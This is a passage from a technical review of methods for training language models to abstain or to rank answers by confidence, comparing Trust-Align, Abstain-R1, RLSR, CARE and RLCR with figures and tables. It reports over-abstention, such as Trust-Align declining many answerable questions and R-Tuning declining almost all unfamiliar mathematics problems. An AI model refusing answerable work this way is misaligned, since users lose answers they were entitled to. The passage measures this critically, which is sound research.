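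The selection was also weak. The 3B model's baseline was wrong on 57% of the declined questions, compared with about 51% if the model had declined at random. Other models averaged 65.7% on the declined questions, not far below their 68.5% on all the answerable ones, so most of what Trust-Align declined was not especially hard.

The Trust-Align model learned to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer, while this benchmark also accepts answers from memory. This difference probably explains only a small part of the abstention, because the search returned the passage the question was based on 91% of the time.

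The same training would also look better on a test with more unanswerable questions. If we count every answer to an unanswerable question as an error, precision over all 1,000 questions rises from about 39% to 47% for the 3B model and from about 51% to 52% for the 7B model.

For a third model, Abstain-R1 3B, most of the apparent training effect came from the prompt. Its developers trained it from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using their own prompt template. It correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, 52 points more than the untuned baseline with the standard prompt. When Thakur and colleagues gave the baseline the Abstain-R1 template, it reached 75.7%, so the template alone produced 40 of the 52 points. The template also accounted for most of the drop in attempts on answerable questions.

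### Rewarding the ranking itself

Some newer methods train a model to rank its answers better and let the operator choose the cutoff. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) introduces RLSR, a reinforcement learning reward based on AURC, and reports a substantially better tradeoff between risk and coverage than several baselines on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Since AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking, this result doesn't show which improved.

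Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, report accuracy separately. In their method, CARE, the model answers several questions many times and states a confidence with each answer. For training on mathematics, they pooled 384 responses, 32 to each of 12 questions. For a chosen limit on risk, they then found the confidence cutoff τ that would release the most answers within that limit. A response with confidence c earns

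(2y − 1) × sign(c − τ) × |c − τ|^p

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p controls how quickly the reward grows with distance from the cutoff. With τ = 0.6 and p = 2, a right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.09, and a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.09. The cutoff depends on the whole pool, so the reward for an answer depends on how the model rated its other answers. CARE also rewards correct answers, and it rewards the model for using a variety of confidence values.

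The main comparison is with RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which rewards each stated confidence for matching whether that answer was right. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the RLCR result first and the CARE result second:

| Training and test questions | Accuracy | AURC | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 73.1% → 73.1% | 19.3 → 12.5 | 0.8% → 42.4% |
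| Mathematics, tested on other subjects | 56.6% → 53.6% | 38.7 → 37.7 | 4.9% → 15.9% |
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 86.1% → 87.6% | 6.1 → 4.4 | 34.7% → 74.7% |
| HotpotQA, tested on other sets | 56.2% → 58.0% | 36.6 → 33.2 | 12.3% → 23.6% |

In the first row, accuracy was the same and AURC fell by a third, so the gain came from ranking. In the second, ranking improved enough to outweigh worse answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, both accuracy and ranking improved, but most of the drop in AURC came from ranking. A perfect ranking would have given an AURC of about 1.0 at RLCR's accuracy and 0.8 at CARE's, so better answers lowered the best possible AURC by only 0.2 points, while the actual AURC fell by 1.7.

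An ablation on mathematics supports the same reading. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed the cutoff-based reward and kept the rest of the training, AURC rose from 12.5 back to 19.3, while accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

Coverage at 5% risk rises from 0.8% to 42.4%, which makes the difference look larger than AURC does. Models trained with RLCR mostly gave round confidence values such as 0.8 or 0.9. If a large group of answers shares the highest confidence and more than 5% of them are wrong, a cutoff must release all of them or none, so coverage at 5% risk is zero. CARE's more varied values let the operator divide such groups. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also chose each cutoff using the graded test answers, so an operator who had to set it in advance might not keep risk within 5%.

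The gains were less consistent when the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model. AURC and accuracy improved on familiar questions, but coverage on unfamiliar ones fell at some risk limits. Their adaptation of RLSR did worse than RLCR on mathematics, with an AURC of 21.7 and similar accuracy. Because they altered the method to fit their setup, this result is weak evidence against the original RLSR.

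Tan and colleagues also point out that an AURC-based reward does not specifically encourage confidence scores that match the model's true probability of being right, so an operator would still need graded answers to choose a cutoff.

### The case for learned abstention

The original R-Tuning paper offers some evidence that training can improve selection as well as answers. The earlier split showed that both contributed to its ParaRel result. According to Terven and colleagues, the paper also used the trained model to score answers from a separate generator, which tests selection without changing the answers. The TruthRL paper's CRAG results are totals that can't be split between selection and answers, but Zhang and colleagues' later experiments supplied the missing comparison.

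Even when a model trained to abstain is no better than a filter at choosing which questions to answer, it avoids the extra computation that P(True), semantic entropy or a separate selector requires. It saves almost no computation compared with a probe or log-probability.

Users also don't need access to a trained model's internals to get an abstention from it. Zong and colleagues, for example, couldn't test a token-probability threshold on GPT-5 mini or Gemini. But a threshold on stated confidence needs only the model's text output, and it did better than I-CALM on GPT-5 mini. The developer of a closed model would have to do any abstention training, and can already see the model's probabilities and hidden states.

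Better performance on new kinds of question would be a stronger argument, and there is some evidence for it. Terven and colleagues ran all their systems on the same 200 questions from each set at a threshold of 60%. On TriviaQA, which supplied the training questions, variant D and the P(True) filter both covered about 46%, but D had a risk of 32.4% and the filter 22.6%. On Natural Questions, D had the lower risk, at 51.0% with 25.2% coverage, compared with 65.5% and 27.5% for the filter. This is suggestive at best, because the filter released only 55 answers there and D's answers may have changed too. The selector had a lower risk on Natural Questions than both, at 39.2%, but covered only 17.0%.

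In a larger test, Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained a model for accuracy alone and a separate classifier to judge its answers, much like the accuracy-only control with a probe. On familiar mathematics questions, this pair nearly matched CARE, with an AURC of 12.8 against 12.5. On other subjects it did worse, with an AURC of 45.2 against 37.7, although the two models' accuracy differed by only about one point. CARE's stated confidence therefore transferred better than the classifier did. This supports training a model to judge its own answers, but CARE still needs an external cutoff to determine when to abstain.

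Results on new questions are less consistent when the model itself is trained to abstain. TruthRL declined very few of the unfamiliar mathematics problems described earlier, while R-Tuning declined almost all of them. The Trust-Align models declined more than half of the Minecraft questions they could have attempted.
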